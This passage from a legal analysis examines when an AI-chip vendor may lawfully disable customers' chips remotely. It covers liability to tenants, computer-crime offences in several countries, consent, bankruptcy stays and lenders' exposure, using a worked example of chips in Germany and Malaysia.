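Disabling a cloud company's chips also stops the work of its customers, who may not know about the vendor's conditions. In *Remote Repossession*, Crootof (2024) warns that digital self-help makes physical harm to third parties more likely, with "no obviously responsible entity".

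Suppose tenants pay $3 an hour for each chip, and the vendor disables the 8,000 chips in Germany for three days, as long as Revlon's distribution centres were closed. The lost rent would be:

8,000 × 72 × $3 = $1.73 million

The tenants' losses could be much larger. Their claims against the cloud company depend on their contracts with it, which may limit compensation to a credit. They have no contract with the vendor, and negligence law often does not cover purely financial losses. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut the power cable to an English factory. The factory recovered its losses on the metal in its furnace when the power failed, but not the profits it lost on metal it could not melt while the power was off.

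German courts also distinguish between owners and people who only lose access. In 1970 the Federal Court of Justice awarded damages for a ship trapped for months in a blocked canal, because its owner could not use it, but awarded nothing for barges that could not enter the canal. The owner of disabled chips resembles the owner of the trapped ship, while tenants are more like a business whose barges could not enter.

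Tenants have a better argument if the shutdown was deliberate. In California, a company may be liable for interfering with a contract if it knew its conduct was substantially certain to disrupt the contract, even if that was not its aim. A vendor that disables a cloud company's chips knows tenants will lose service, so it would have to argue that the shutdown was justified.

### Wrongful disablement after a false alarm

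Suppose a vendor monitors 100,000 chips. In one month, 1,000 miss a report because of ordinary faults, and another 200 because someone has smuggled them. If the vendor disables every chip that missed a report, five out of six will belong to honest owners. Their share could be even higher, because a disabling command works only on chips that are online. A smuggler can keep chips disconnected, while an honest owner whose reporting software has crashed probably still has a working connection.

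A vendor that disables chips by mistake may owe the owner compensation for lost business, and its contract might not limit that liability. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, although it can limit them for an ordinary breach of contract. German law does not let a company exclude liability in advance for its own deliberate wrongdoing. A vendor that honestly believed the chips were stolen would argue that it did not mean to wrong anyone, even though it disabled the chips intentionally.

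An emergency injunction may be the owner's most useful remedy. Fulmer advises customers to gather evidence that they dispute the supplier's claim in good faith, that the supplier skipped agreed procedures and that a shutdown would cause harm that money can't repair. An injunction is most valuable before the shutdown, but an honest owner can't seek one in time if the vendor gives no notice.

### Who could disable the chips in the example

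The rules for business equipment probably work out as follows.

| Who wants to disable the chips | United States | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid seller with a security interest | Yes, after default and without a breach of the peace, but lawyers dispute remote use | Probably, if the contract clearly allows it | Probably only with a court order |
| Lessor after termination | Similar to an unpaid seller | Probably, if the contract clearly allows it | Probably only with a court order |
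| Fully paid vendor enforcing a rule of conduct | Perhaps, if the current owner consented | Only with very clear consent from the current owner | Probably only with a court order |

The vendor in the example received its $300 million, so it can't use the remedies of an unpaid seller. German rules on possession normally apply to goods in Germany, so they would probably cover the 8,000 chips there even if the contract chose Californian law. If the vendor disabled those chips without a court order, the German company could demand that it restore them, and the lender, which may formally own the chips, could claim damages. Sending the command might also be a computer crime, and the German company's insolvency restricts the vendor further (later sections discuss both).

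The lender, by contrast, holds an unpaid $200 million debt but cannot disable the chips itself. In the United States, it could ask the vendor to send the command on its behalf, and under the official comments to section 9-609 it would be responsible for what the vendor did. In Germany, it would probably need a court order too. The lender has little reason to want a long shutdown, since it hopes to sell the chips in working order.

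The Malaysian company never agreed to remote disablement, so the vendor can't rely on its consent for the other 2,000 chips. If the company bought them honestly, it could claim compensation for losing the use of them. If it took part in smuggling, a court would have less sympathy, but the vendor would need better evidence of that than missing reports. If the reports stopped because someone disconnected the chips, the vendor couldn't switch them off remotely anyway.

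## When remote disablement is a computer crime

A vendor that wrongly disables chips may owe their owner compensation, and the employees who send the command may also commit a crime. Legislatures wrote computer-misuse laws mainly to catch hackers, but the wording generally covers anyone who impairs a computer without permission, including its manufacturer.

Prosecutors usually have to prove that the law protects the computer, that the defendant accessed it or sent it a command, that this impaired it, that the defendant acted intentionally, and that nobody entitled to authorise the act had done so. If a vendor deliberately switches off a cloud company's chips, the first four are easy to prove, so most of the argument would be about authorisation.

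### The offences

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Its damage offence applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a program, code or command and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. Almost any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce is protected, even one abroad if its use affects American commerce. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so the chip doesn't have to be physically harmed.

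Slowing a chip down may be enough to count as a computer crime. In *Fink v. Time Warner Cable* (2011), customers alleged that their internet provider had deliberately disrupted their file-sharing and Skype calls. A federal court let the claims that required only access and damage go ahead, according to internetcases' *Case shows the surprising narrowness of a key hacking statute definition*.

The maximum sentence for the damage offence is normally ten years if the damage affects ten or more computers in a year or causes losses of at least $5,000. Losses include revenue lost while the service is down. At the rent of $3 per chip per hour used earlier, the 8,000 chips in Germany earn $24,000 an hour, so a shutdown would reach the $5,000 threshold in about 12 minutes. The owner could then also sue under the same statute. Threatening to damage a computer in order to extort money is a separate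 offence.

In England, section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* prohibits unauthorised acts done with intent to impair a computer, or with recklessness as to whether they will impair it. Temporary impairment counts. The defendant must also know that the act is unauthorised, and the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, distinguishes this knowledge from mere recklessness. Section 1 prohibits unauthorised access to programs or data, with a maximum sentence of two years.

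The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to create criminal offences in their own law. Section 303a of the German Criminal Code prohibits unlawfully deleting, suppressing or altering data or making it unusable. Section 303b, on computer sabotage, carries higher penalties for seriously disrupting data processing that matters to someone else's business. In China, article 285 of the Criminal Law covers intruding into certain state systems, and illegally taking data from other computers or controlling them. Article 286 covers disrupting how a system works.

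| Law | Harm | State of mind | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CFAA damage offence | Any impairment of data, a program or a system | Intent to cause damage | Usually 10 years above the thresholds |
| England: section 3 | None has to occur if the defendant intended impairment or was reckless about it | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, plus intent or recklessness about impairment | 10 years |
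| EU directive: system interference | Serious hindering or interruption | Intent | Each state must allow at least 2 years, or 5 for serious damage |
| Germany: section 303b | Significant disruption of important data processing | Intent | 5 years if it affects a business, 10 in especially serious cases |
| China: article 286 | A system that can't run normally, with serious consequences | Intent | 5 years, more in especially serious cases |

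### Who can authorise a shutdown

Section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has the most precise test of authorisation. An act is unauthorised unless the person doing it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done, or has consent from someone who is. The EU directive's test is whether the owner "or another right holder" of the system, or of part of it, gave permission, and whether national law allows the act. The CFAA doesn't define authorisation.

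A cloud company that owns and runs its chips can clearly consent to remote disablement. When one company owns the chips and another operates them, either might be able to consent under the English test, if both have responsibility for the computer and the power to decide. A cautious vendor would get consent from both, and from any lender that formally owns the chips.

A tenant controls its own programs and data, not the chip. A user's permission may not be enough to authorise access to a company's computers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook users had allowed another website to collect information from their accounts, but a federal appeals court held that the website's access was unauthorised after Facebook told it to stop. By the same reasoning, a tenant couldn't authorise a vendor to disable a cloud company's chips.

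The tenant's own rights may matter, though, because a shutdown cuts the tenant off from its data, and both the English and German offences cover interference with access to data. The vendor can rely more safely on the cloud company's consent if that company's contracts with tenants allow it to suspend service.

A vendor might argue that its copyright in the firmware lets it authorise changes. Sony made a similar argument after an update disabled a customer's Sony Dash, an internet-connected device. In *Grisafi v. Sony Electronics* (2019), a federal court in New Jersey allowed the customer's trespass claim to proceed because the update had allegedly made the physical device useless, whoever owned the software.

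The first buyer can't normally consent on behalf of later owners. Once the German company has sold 2,000 chips, it no longer decides what happens to them, so the new owner has to give its own consent.

### How specific the consent must be

Permission to enter a computer or update it doesn't necessarily include permission to damage it. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to his former employer. The English High Court held that a company that accepts email doesn't consent to messages sent to disrupt its system. American courts have reached a similar result for insiders. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an IT manager with full access to his employer's system deleted files and disabled backups before leaving. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because his access didn't authorise that damage.

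Similarly, a chip vendor can update a chip that accepts firmware it has signed, but the chip's owner may have agreed only to improvements and security fixes.

A vague warning may not protect a vendor from a CFAA claim. In 2007 Apple released an update that allegedly disabled iPhones whose owners had unlocked them. Apple had warned in capital letters that the update "may" leave such phones permanently inoperable. In *In re Apple* (2008), a federal court in California found the word "may" too ambiguous to defeat the CFAA claim. Sony's terms in *Grisafi* were even vaguer. They mentioned changing or deleting features but not disabling the whole device, and the court let that CFAA claim proceed too. Both courts were deciding only whether the allegations could support a claim, not whether Apple or Sony had broken the law.

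Printer owners have brought similar lawsuits over HP updates that blocked other companies' cartridges. HP settled one group of cases in 2018 for $1.5 million and another in 2025, both without a trial.

In the English case *R v Whitaker* (1993), magistrates in Scunthorpe convicted a software developer under the Computer Misuse Act for using a time lock to stop a client from using a program during a payment dispute. He still owned the copyright, but the contract didn't provide for a lock. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a clear clause agreed beforehand could have prevented the conviction.

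A clause that protects a chip vendor would therefore state that the vendor may disable specified chips, and when and how it may do so. A clause that only allows the vendor to update the firmware is not enough.

### Withdrawn consent and void clauses

The owner might withdraw its consent before the vendor sends the command. In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), a trespass case in Open Casebook's *OIL Casebook Topic VIII*, an internet provider told a company to stop sending bulk email to the provider's subscribers. When the company continued and evaded the provider's filters, a federal court ordered it to stop. In *Power Ventures*, the court gave weight to a similar warning letter under the CFAA.

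Neither company had paid for a lasting right to use the computers, whereas a chip vendor would argue that it sold the chips partly in exchange for the buyer's consent. The buyer may then breach the contract by withdrawing that consent, but it is less clear whether the withdrawal ends the consent under criminal law. If the buyer clearly objects, it is safer for the vendor to go to court before sending any command to the chips. In Germany, consent to an act that would otherwise be a crime can generally be revoked, which is consistent with the reasoning on possession in the battery case.

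If a court later finds the disablement clause void, the consent it contains is probably void too, at least in Germany. Whether the vendor's employees are criminally liable would then depend partly on what they believed. In England, an honest belief that the clause was valid could be a defence, because the prosecution must prove that they knew they lacked authorisation. German law would probably treat the same belief as a mistake about the law, which is an excuse only if it was unavoidable. A large company with lawyers would find that hard to show after the battery ruling. The law is less settled under the CFAA on whether a defendant must know that it lacked authorisation as well as intend the damage.

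### What *Van Buren* changed

The leading US decision on computer access is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He had valid credentials, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors said he had exceeded his authorised access.

The Supreme Court disagreed. It adopted a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or can't enter a computer or a particular part of it. Van Buren could open the database, so his improper motive didn't make the search a CFAA offence.

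In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can also limit access. The law professor Orin Kerr, who had argued that only technical barriers should count, told the ABA Journal in *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that the decision "doesn't answer everything". The digital rights group EFF thinks the Court's reasoning makes it hard to treat violations of terms of service as crimes.

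Kerr's approach usually protects users from prosecution for breaking a website's terms, but it could also protect AI chip vendors. The vendor holds the signing key, so the chip accepts its command as genuine, and under this approach the access would count as authorised. A vendor that used the key only to read the chip's location might therefore avoid the access offence, even if the contract didn't allow that use.

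But *Van Buren* concerned obtaining information, not causing damage. Under the statute's wording, the damage offence depends on whether the vendor had authority to cause the damage, which a valid key doesn't prove. The Court noted that Van Buren's search had not impaired the database, whereas a shutdown command would impair the chip. The decision therefore helps a vendor that collects data much more than one that disables hardware.

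### Locks installed before the sale

A vendor can also build in a lock that activates later without a further command. In *North Texas Preventive Imaging v. Eisenberg* (1996), the defendants intended to disable medical imaging software the plaintiff used with a "time bomb", according to Control Global. A federal court in California refused to dismiss the CFAA claim, reasoning that delivering the disabling code on a floppy disk could count as transmitting it. The ruling didn't decide whether the defendants were liable.

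That reasoning could extend to code inside a chip, since selling the chip delivers the code. But a manufacturer isn't liable for every defect. In *Thurmond v. Compaq Computer Corporation* (2001), customers complained of faulty code in their computers' floppy drive controllers. They lost because they had too little evidence of damage. Congress also amended the CFAA in 2001 to bar civil claims for negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware, but a lock that a vendor adds on purpose isn't negligent design.

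The Polish train dispute is the closest modern example, though the central facts are still contested. Several Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag stopped working after maintenance at independent workshops. One workshop, SPS, hired the hacking group Dragon Sector to find out why. The group reported software locks that depended on the date, how long a train had stood still, or whether its GPS position was inside an independent workshop (Woźniak 2024, *Newag admits*). One train allegedly locked itself from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the findings credible.

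Newag denies installing any locks. Newag (2025) called the hackers' claims untrue and their interference a threat to safety. It sued SPS and Dragon Sector for about €1.4 million, partly for copyright infringement, and the first hearing was in August 2024. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for the trains' downtime. Gizmodo cited a Polish report that the country's anti-corruption bureau was investigating.

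Dragon Sector told Railway Technology that nobody could update the trains' software remotely. If the group is right about the locks, they were either in the trains at delivery or added during servicing. RAILTARGET reported that Newag had attributed the stoppages to a "safety system" that 20,000 pages of documentation didn't mention. A buyer can't easily consent to a function it hasn't been told about, so a chip vendor that discloses its lock before the sale is in a much stronger position than one that hides an identical lock.

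### Commands, updates and location checks

The method affects the risk. The table assumes that the current owner has not consented.

| What the vendor does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Sends a disabling command | Fits the damage offences in all the systems above |
| Sends an update that secretly disables or slows the chip | Much the same, even if the owner installs it |
| Refuses to send an update | Usually no computer crime, because the vendor does nothing to the chip |
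| Collects location data | No damage, but possibly unauthorised access |

A vendor that withholds an update may still breach a contract or competition law. The law is less clear on expiring certificates, which are discussed later.

Location checks carry less risk of criminal liability when the owner has installed the reporting software and knows what it sends than when a hidden function reports to the vendor. English criminal law covers causing a computer to output data without permission. The comparable German offence, section 202a, requires the defendant to overcome protection against access, so it probably wouldn't cover obtaining a network reply that is openly available. Reading a tenant's data would need separate permission even if the cloud company had agreed to share the chip's location.

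### Acting on a government's orders

If the owner refuses to authorise disablement, an American agency could authorise it instead. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. In April 2021, the FBI used a court warrant to delete hackers' code from hundreds of email servers in the United States without first asking their owners. A vendor that disabled chips in America under a similar warrant would have a good defence.

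An informal request from the Bureau of Industry and Security would protect a vendor less than a written order. The exemption covers the agency's own lawful activity, and a vendor that acts on a suggestion may still be making a private decision. The vendor should ask for a written order that identifies the chips and the legal authority for the order.

An American order doesn't by itself authorise anything under foreign law. Section 10 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* preserves only British powers of search, inspection and seizure. Under the EU directive, authorisation similarly depends on the owner's permission or national law, so a German prosecutor would ask whether German law allowed the shutdown. The American order might affect the decision to prosecute, or the sentence. If the vendor faces punishment in one country for obeying the other, computer-misuse law can't resolve the conflict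 (see enforcement across borders).

### The chips in Malaysia

The Malaysian company never consented, so a vendor that disabled the company's 2,000 chips remotely from California could face charges in both the United States and Malaysia.

The CFAA would probably cover the Malaysian servers if they had American customers or otherwise affected American commerce. The losses would pass the Act's $5,000 threshold within an hour. Malaysia's Computer Crimes Act 1997, which the government has planned to replace, prohibits unauthorised modification of a computer's contents. A command that changed the chips' firmware or stored settings would fit that offence. The Malaysian Act's test for consent resembles England's, and the Act can apply to people outside Malaysia.

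Evidence that chips were smuggled wouldn't automatically mean that their owner had consented to the vendor disabling them. A company can own chips that it obtained in breach of export rules, and computer-misuse laws don't generally let a private vendor punish it for the breach. A smuggler may be reluctant to complain to the police, but the chips may have passed to an honest buyer without the vendor knowing.

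The vendor could ask the Malaysian company to accept its disablement clause in return for support or new software. If the company agreed freely and knew what the clause allowed, the vendor would have the consent it now lacks. Otherwise, the vendor needs an order from a Malaysian court or another Malaysian authority with the power to make one.

The chips may also have been moved from Malaysia to China, and without reports from them, the vendor might not know that it was sending its command there. Under a 2011 Chinese judicial interpretation, disabling ten computer systems can count as "serious consequences" under article 286 of the Criminal Law, and disabling 50 as "especially serious". At eight chips per server, 2,000 chips would fill 250 servers, which is above both thresholds if each server counts as one system. China's Supreme People's Court has approved the conviction of a man who unlocked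 construction machines that their manufacturer could disable remotely when buyers missed payments. The case shows that a seller's locking system has some protection under Chinese law, but those buyers still owed money, so the protection may not extend to chips that have been paid for in full.

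## What happens in insolvency

The German buyer still has 8,000 chips, but its managers lose control of them when a court opens insolvency proceedings. The court appoints an administrator, who takes over the company's property (the estate) and either sells it or keeps the business running for the benefit of all creditors. Only the administrator can then consent to remote disablement on the company's behalf. The administrator has good reason to refuse, because the chips are probably the most valuable thing the company owns.

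Neoclouds are exposed to this kind of failure. In Haynes Boone's *Moerdler in Bisnow* (2026), a lawyer warns that they sign 15-year data-centre leases while their customers commit for at most three years, and sometimes only by the hour.

### The vendor's claim in Germany

The estate contains everything the company owns when the proceedings open and anything it acquires during them. The 2,000 chips in Malaysia are no longer part of it. The administrator may be able to recover them if the company sold them to keep them from its creditors and the Malaysian company knew this.

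Under section 103 of Germany's Insolvency Code, the administrator can choose whether to continue a contract that neither side has completely performed. If the vendor has delivered the chips and has no other duties, the administrator has no such choice, and the vendor is simply a creditor to whom the insolvent buyer owes reports. Section 45 converts the claim to those reports into money at its estimated value.

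The estimate will be low unless the contract set a price. If that price was $1,000 per missing report, the buyer owes the $12 million calculated earlier. But if ordinary creditors receive 5 cents on the dollar, the vendor gets $600,000. Court fines for refusing to report rank behind ordinary debts, so they give an insolvent company little reason to comply.

The vendor does better if it still owes something the administrator needs, such as security updates. To get them, the administrator has to continue the contract, including its reporting duties, which the estate must then meet in full. If the administrator refuses to continue the contract, the vendor can claim damages as an ordinary creditor. The vendor should therefore put support and attestation in the same contract, since an administrator could continue a separate support contract and drop the attestation contract.

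An ordinary creditor can't enforce its claim outside the proceedings. Disabling the chips to make the administrator send reports would very probably be unlawful, even if the buyer had validly agreed to it. German proceedings do not automatically restrain a vendor in California, but the administrator can ask an American court to recognise them and order the vendor not to interfere with the chips.

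### The automatic stay in the United States

If the buyer is instead an American company with its chips in Texas, it would probably file under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which is for companies that want to reorganise. Under Chapter 7, as *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* explains, the company stops operating and a trustee sells its assets.

Either filing immediately triggers the automatic stay, which freezes creditors' actions without a judge's order. Among other things, creditors may not try to collect debts from before the filing or "exercise control over property of the estate". Remote disablement falls under the ban on exercising control. Congress added that ban in 1984, and according to the Supreme Court in *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), reproduced by FindLaw, it extended the stay to acts that change the state of physical property without taking it away.

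Bankruptcy courts had already reached this result for cars. Some lenders fit a device that stops a car from starting if the borrower misses a payment. In an article reprinted by the American Bankruptcy Institute, Moringiello found that every bankruptcy court to consider such devices treated disabling the car as interference with the debtor's property. In *Horace* (2015), the court held that a lender had violated the stay by leaving its device active after the borrowers filed. The court considered even the warning sounds before each payment an attempt to collect a debt, and compared them to mailing a monthly bill.

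A vendor that disabled the 8,000 chips after the filing would therefore violate the stay, whatever its contract allowed. The court could hold the vendor in contempt and order it to restore the chips. The vendor could ask the court to lift the stay, but it would have to show cause, and the lender would probably oppose the request.

The stay does not prevent the vendor from receiving reports that the company chooses to send. Asking for a missing report is probably also lawful if the vendor doesn't demand money for it. Rule 2004 of the bankruptcy rules also lets the vendor ask the court to order an examination of the company's records and managers, which might reveal who bought the other 2,000 chips. The stay doesn't normally protect those chips because they no longer belong to the company, but the other laws discussed earlier still do.

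### Acting and merely withholding

In *Fulton*, Chicago had impounded cars over unpaid fines and kept them after their owners filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court held that merely keeping property does not violate the ban on exercising control over it. The ban covers acts that disturb the state of affairs at the time of the filing, and the city had left things as they were.

A vendor that disabled chips before the filing could make the same argument for leaving them off. But the Court decided only one question, and Justice Sotomayor pointed out that keeping the cars might still violate the ban on collecting debts or the separate duty to hand over estate property. That duty applies to anyone with "possession, custody, or control" of it. The bankrupt company could argue that a vendor controls a chip if only the vendor can make it work again.

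A chip that needs a new code every month is a harder case. In *Hampton* (2005), a car lender used a device that required a new code every 30 days. The court did not object to the device itself, but held that the lender violated the stay by making the borrower phone for each code after she filed for bankruptcy. In *Grisard-Van Roey* (2007), a lender that kept supplying the right codes did not violate the stay.

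Both decisions came before *Fulton*, so a vendor could now argue that refusing to issue a code is only withholding. However, Chicago already had the cars when their owners filed, whereas a chip running on the day of filing would stop without the code. The chip's owner seems to have the better argument, because the refusal changes the state of affairs that the stay is meant to preserve. Even if that argument fails, a vendor that refuses in order to collect a debt probably violates the stay.

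A right that ends automatically may fall outside the stay. In *United States v. Kansas Personal Communications Services* (2000), a telephone company had bought radio licences that cancelled automatically if it missed its instalments. A federal court held that the cancellation involved no "act" and so did not violate the stay. A vendor might argue the same about a permission that expires on a fixed date. But the government had created those licences with that limit, and the company never owned the radio spectrum, whereas a chip buyer owns its chips.

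### Clauses triggered by insolvency

A contract might let the vendor terminate it, or disable the chips, as soon as the buyer becomes insolvent. American lawyers call such terms ipso facto clauses, and section 365(e) of the Bankruptcy Code generally makes them unenforceable in contracts that are still running. BCLP's *Enforceability of Termination on Bankruptcy or Ipso Facto* explains that if courts enforced them, a bankrupt company could almost never keep a contract it needed. Thomson Reuters notes that when a bankruptcy case begins, this rule and the automatic stay together prevent a licensor from cutting off software that runs the company's infrastructure.

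An exception covers contracts in which the law lets one side refuse to deal with a substitute. DailyDAC gives the example of an opera soprano, whom a bankrupt opera house cannot force to sing in a shopping mall by transferring her contract. Software licensors often rely on this exception, and a chip vendor could use it to end a licence for its management software. The exception would not give the vendor any right to disable the hardware.

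A clause that lets the vendor disable hardware after missed reports is not an ipso facto clause, because it applies to solvent companies too. It may remain valid during the bankruptcy, but the stay prevents the vendor from using it without the court's permission.

### Keeping or rejecting the contract

A bankrupt American company can continue ("assume") or reject a contract under which both sides still have important duties. If the vendor has no such duties left, the company's duty to report becomes an ordinary claim, as in Germany. In Chapter 7, a charge for missed reports may rank even lower, because penalties that don't compensate for an actual loss are paid after other creditors' claims.

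If the vendor still runs an attestation service or provides updates, the company may want to continue the contract. To do so, it must accept the whole contract, including its burdens, and remedy past breaches. Remedying them could be impossible here, because the company can't produce six months of reports from chips it no longer has. Courts disagree about whether a past breach of this kind prevents a company from continuing a contract. The Code excuses the company from paying penalties for breaching non-monetary duties, and the $1,000 charges might count as such penalties.

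Rejection does not undo the sale. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), a bankrupt company rejected a contract that let another company use its trademarks. The US Supreme Court held that rejection counts as a breach, so the other company kept the rights it had already received. Under this rule, a chip buyer that rejects its contract keeps the chips, and the vendor has a claim for damages.

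The stay would still apply if a vendor cited *Tempnology* to argue that rejection can't take away its right to disable the chips because it had already received that right, as the licensee had in that case. That licensee wanted to continue using trademarks, whereas the vendor wants to interfere with property that belongs to the estate. The vendor also has no security interest to support its claim.

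### Selling the chips

The company, or its trustee, can sell the chips under section 363 of the Code. Mondaq's *The Impact of Bankruptcy on IP Litigation and Licensing Part 2* explains that a sale outside the ordinary course of business requires notice and a hearing. The court can approve a sale free of other people's interests in the chips if any one of five conditions is met, for example if the holder of the interest consents or could be forced to accept money instead. A lender's claim then usually moves from the chips to the sale proceeds.

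The purchaser never agreed to the vendor's three conditions, so they don't bind it. If the vendor relied on the Californian cases about restrictions on goods, the trustee would ask the court to remove the restriction as part of the sale. The vendor should therefore attend the hearing and ask the court to require the purchaser to sign the vendor's terms. It may have to act quickly. NFN8, a Bitcoin mining company that sold machines to investors and leased them back, filed for Chapter 11 on 2 February 2026. ElevenFlo's *NFN8 Group Bankruptcy* records that a hearing on the bidding rules for almost all its assets was set for 9 March, five weeks later.

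The vendor has more influence over software. Thomson Reuters notes that a company usually can't transfer a licence without the licensor's consent. A purchaser may agree to send reports in return for the vendor's management software and support. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) describes what an AI company really "owns" as a threshold question in any restructuring. Bidders will want to know which licences come with the chips.

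Chips sold in bankruptcy can also reach buyers the conditions were meant to exclude. *Preventing Foreign Adversaries from Exfiltrating National Security Technologies Through Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2020) warns that foreign adversaries can use bankruptcy sales to acquire sensitive technology. A trustee wants the highest price, and a smuggler's front company may offer it. Court approval of the sale does not remove the need for an export licence.

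### What regulators can still do

The stay has an exception for government bodies when they enforce their "police and regulatory power". In 1998, the law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention extended this exception to acts to control a bankrupt company's property. The current wording, quoted in Buchanan's *Police and Regulatory Powers, Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code*, also covers enforcing judgments, except those for money.

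*In re Luis Manuel Ruiz Ruiz* (2024) shows how far the exception reaches. Puerto Rico's milk regulator had revoked a bankrupt farmer's licence for milk trafficking and ordered him to sell his production quota. When he didn't, the regulator planned to auction it. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the quota belonged to his bankruptcy estate but held that the auction did not violate the stay. In applying the exception, courts ask whether the government is mainly protecting its own finances, and whether it is carrying out public policy or settling a private dispute. The regulator would have received none of the proceeds, and it was protecting the milk supply.

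By the same reasoning, the Bureau of Industry and Security could probably order a bankrupt cloud company to report where its chips are, if export law gave it that power. Collecting a fine for past failures to report would be harder. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *§ 362(b)(4)*, a bankruptcy court held in November 2024 that the exception did not cover a fine on an oil and gas company for failing to meet its reporting and payment obligations, because the fine was for a past wrong.

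The US Bankruptcy Code also prohibits a government body from revoking a licence solely over a debt that bankruptcy can discharge. The Supreme Court held this in *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc* (2003), where the US communications regulator had cancelled a bankrupt company's radio licences for missed payments. Revoking an export licence because chips have disappeared would not break that rule.

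The exception does not apply to the vendor, even if it shares the regulator's aim. The vendor can report its suspicions and leave the agency to act. Courts have disagreed about whether the exception covers regulatory cases that private companies start. JD Supra's *The Police Power Clash Continues* describes two conflicting rulings from 2009 on chipmakers facing complaints at the US International Trade Commission, which investigates unfair imports. One let the investigation continue and the other held that the stay applied. On appeal from the second ruling, a district court sided with the commission in *United States International Trade Commission v. Jaffe* (2010).

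### Running contracts in other countries

Section 119 of Germany's Insolvency Code invalidates agreements that exclude or limit in advance the administrator's choice under section 103. In 2012, the Federal Court of Justice struck down a clause that ended an energy supply contract when the customer became insolvent. Ten years later, in a case about a bus company, it held that such clauses can be valid if the parties had good reasons for them when they signed. Preventing the diversion of sensitive chips might be a good reason to end a support contract, but it is a weaker reason to disable chips that the administrator is keeping where they are supposed to be.

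England has no general equivalent of the administrator's choice under section 103. Administrators can simply stop performing a contract, which leaves the vendor with an unsecured claim, and liquidators can formally disclaim unprofitable ones. But under section 233B of the Insolvency Act 1986, added in 2020, a term in a supply contract has no effect if it lets the supplier terminate, or "do any other thing", because the customer has become insolvent. The supplier also can't terminate over breaches from before the insolvency, or make payment of old debts a condition of continuing to supply.

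The English rule still lets a vendor terminate if the administrators miss a report after their appointment. Its restriction on acting on earlier breaches covers only ending the contract or the supply, so it doesn't clearly stop a vendor from disabling chips over reports missed before the insolvency. A vendor that did this would have to defend itself under the laws on interference with goods and computer misuse. Section 233B arguably does not apply at all once the vendor has delivered everything it agreed to supply.

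The EU's 2019 restructuring directive covers companies that are in difficulty but can still avoid insolvency. While a court-ordered freeze on debt enforcement protects the company, creditors may not end essential contracts or refuse to perform them merely because it hasn't paid earlier debts. They also can't rely on clauses triggered by the restructuring itself. An attestation service would be essential if the chips stopped working without it. But the first rule concerns unpaid debts, so a vendor could argue that it doesn't cover missing reports.

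Article 18 of China's Enterprise Bankruptcy Law of 2006, which the legislature began revising in 2025, lets the administrator choose whether to continue a contract, much as German law does, and sets deadlines. The contract ends if the administrator doesn't tell the other party within two months that it will continue, or doesn't answer that party's request for a decision within 30 days. A vendor that must continue can demand security, and the contract ends if the administrator provides none. The 2006 law does not expressly ban clauses triggered by insolvency, so judges have more discretion over them than in Germany or England.

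### What the lender stands to lose

Loans against chips are now large. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a $2.6 billion loan that financed 70% of the cost of GPUs for the American neocloud CoreWeave, which guaranteed the loan. Another loan, for $8.5 billion, relied on a contract with Meta, and its lenders generally have no claim against CoreWeave beyond the pledged assets. A shutdown would especially harm lenders of the second kind, because the chips would lose their value and the customer might stop paying.

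A right to disable chips lowers their value as security even if nobody uses it. Suppose a lender advances 70% of the value of new chips, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the vendor will disable them all and leave them worthless. For the 10,000 chips in the example, the most it would lend is:

without the risk: 70% × $300 million = $210 million

with the risk: 70% × 90% × $300 million = $189 million

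The German buyer borrowed $200 million, which is within the first limit but above the second. A lender that had studied the vendor's terms might have refused the loan or charged more for it.

The chips are also older by the time of the insolvency. In *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, Feeley (2026) cites data showing that rents for Nvidia's H100 chip fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, and argues that chips lose value faster than borrowers repay the loans against them. The table assumes that the buyer still owes the full $200 million and that used chips sell for half their original price, or $15,000. In Germany, when a lender formally owns chips as security, the administrator rather than the lender sells those in the company's possession and normally keeps 9% of the proceeds for the estate, plus any VAT, which the table leaves out.

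| The 8,000 chips | Sale proceeds | Lender receives | Lender's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, with no risk of disablement | $120 million | $109.2 million | $90.8 million |
| Working, but bidders deduct 10% for the risk | $108 million | $98.3 million | $101.7 million |
| Disabled, and sold for parts at $500 each | $4 million | $3.6 million | $196.4 million |

The lender loses heavily even in the first case, because prices have fallen and 2,000 chips are missing. If it had received copies of the monthly reports, it would have known about the missing chips and could have demanded repayment while the buyer was still solvent. Attestation and audits can therefore make chips better security, although remote disablement makes them worse.

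Since the lender is not a party to the sale, it needs its own agreement with the vendor. It would probably ask the vendor to:

- send it every warning about missing reports, and give it perhaps 60 days to solve the problem before taking any action;
- leave alone all chips that are still where they should be;
- accept any lawful purchaser from the lender or the administrator, and provide that purchaser with software and support;
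- pay for the loss if it disables chips wrongly.

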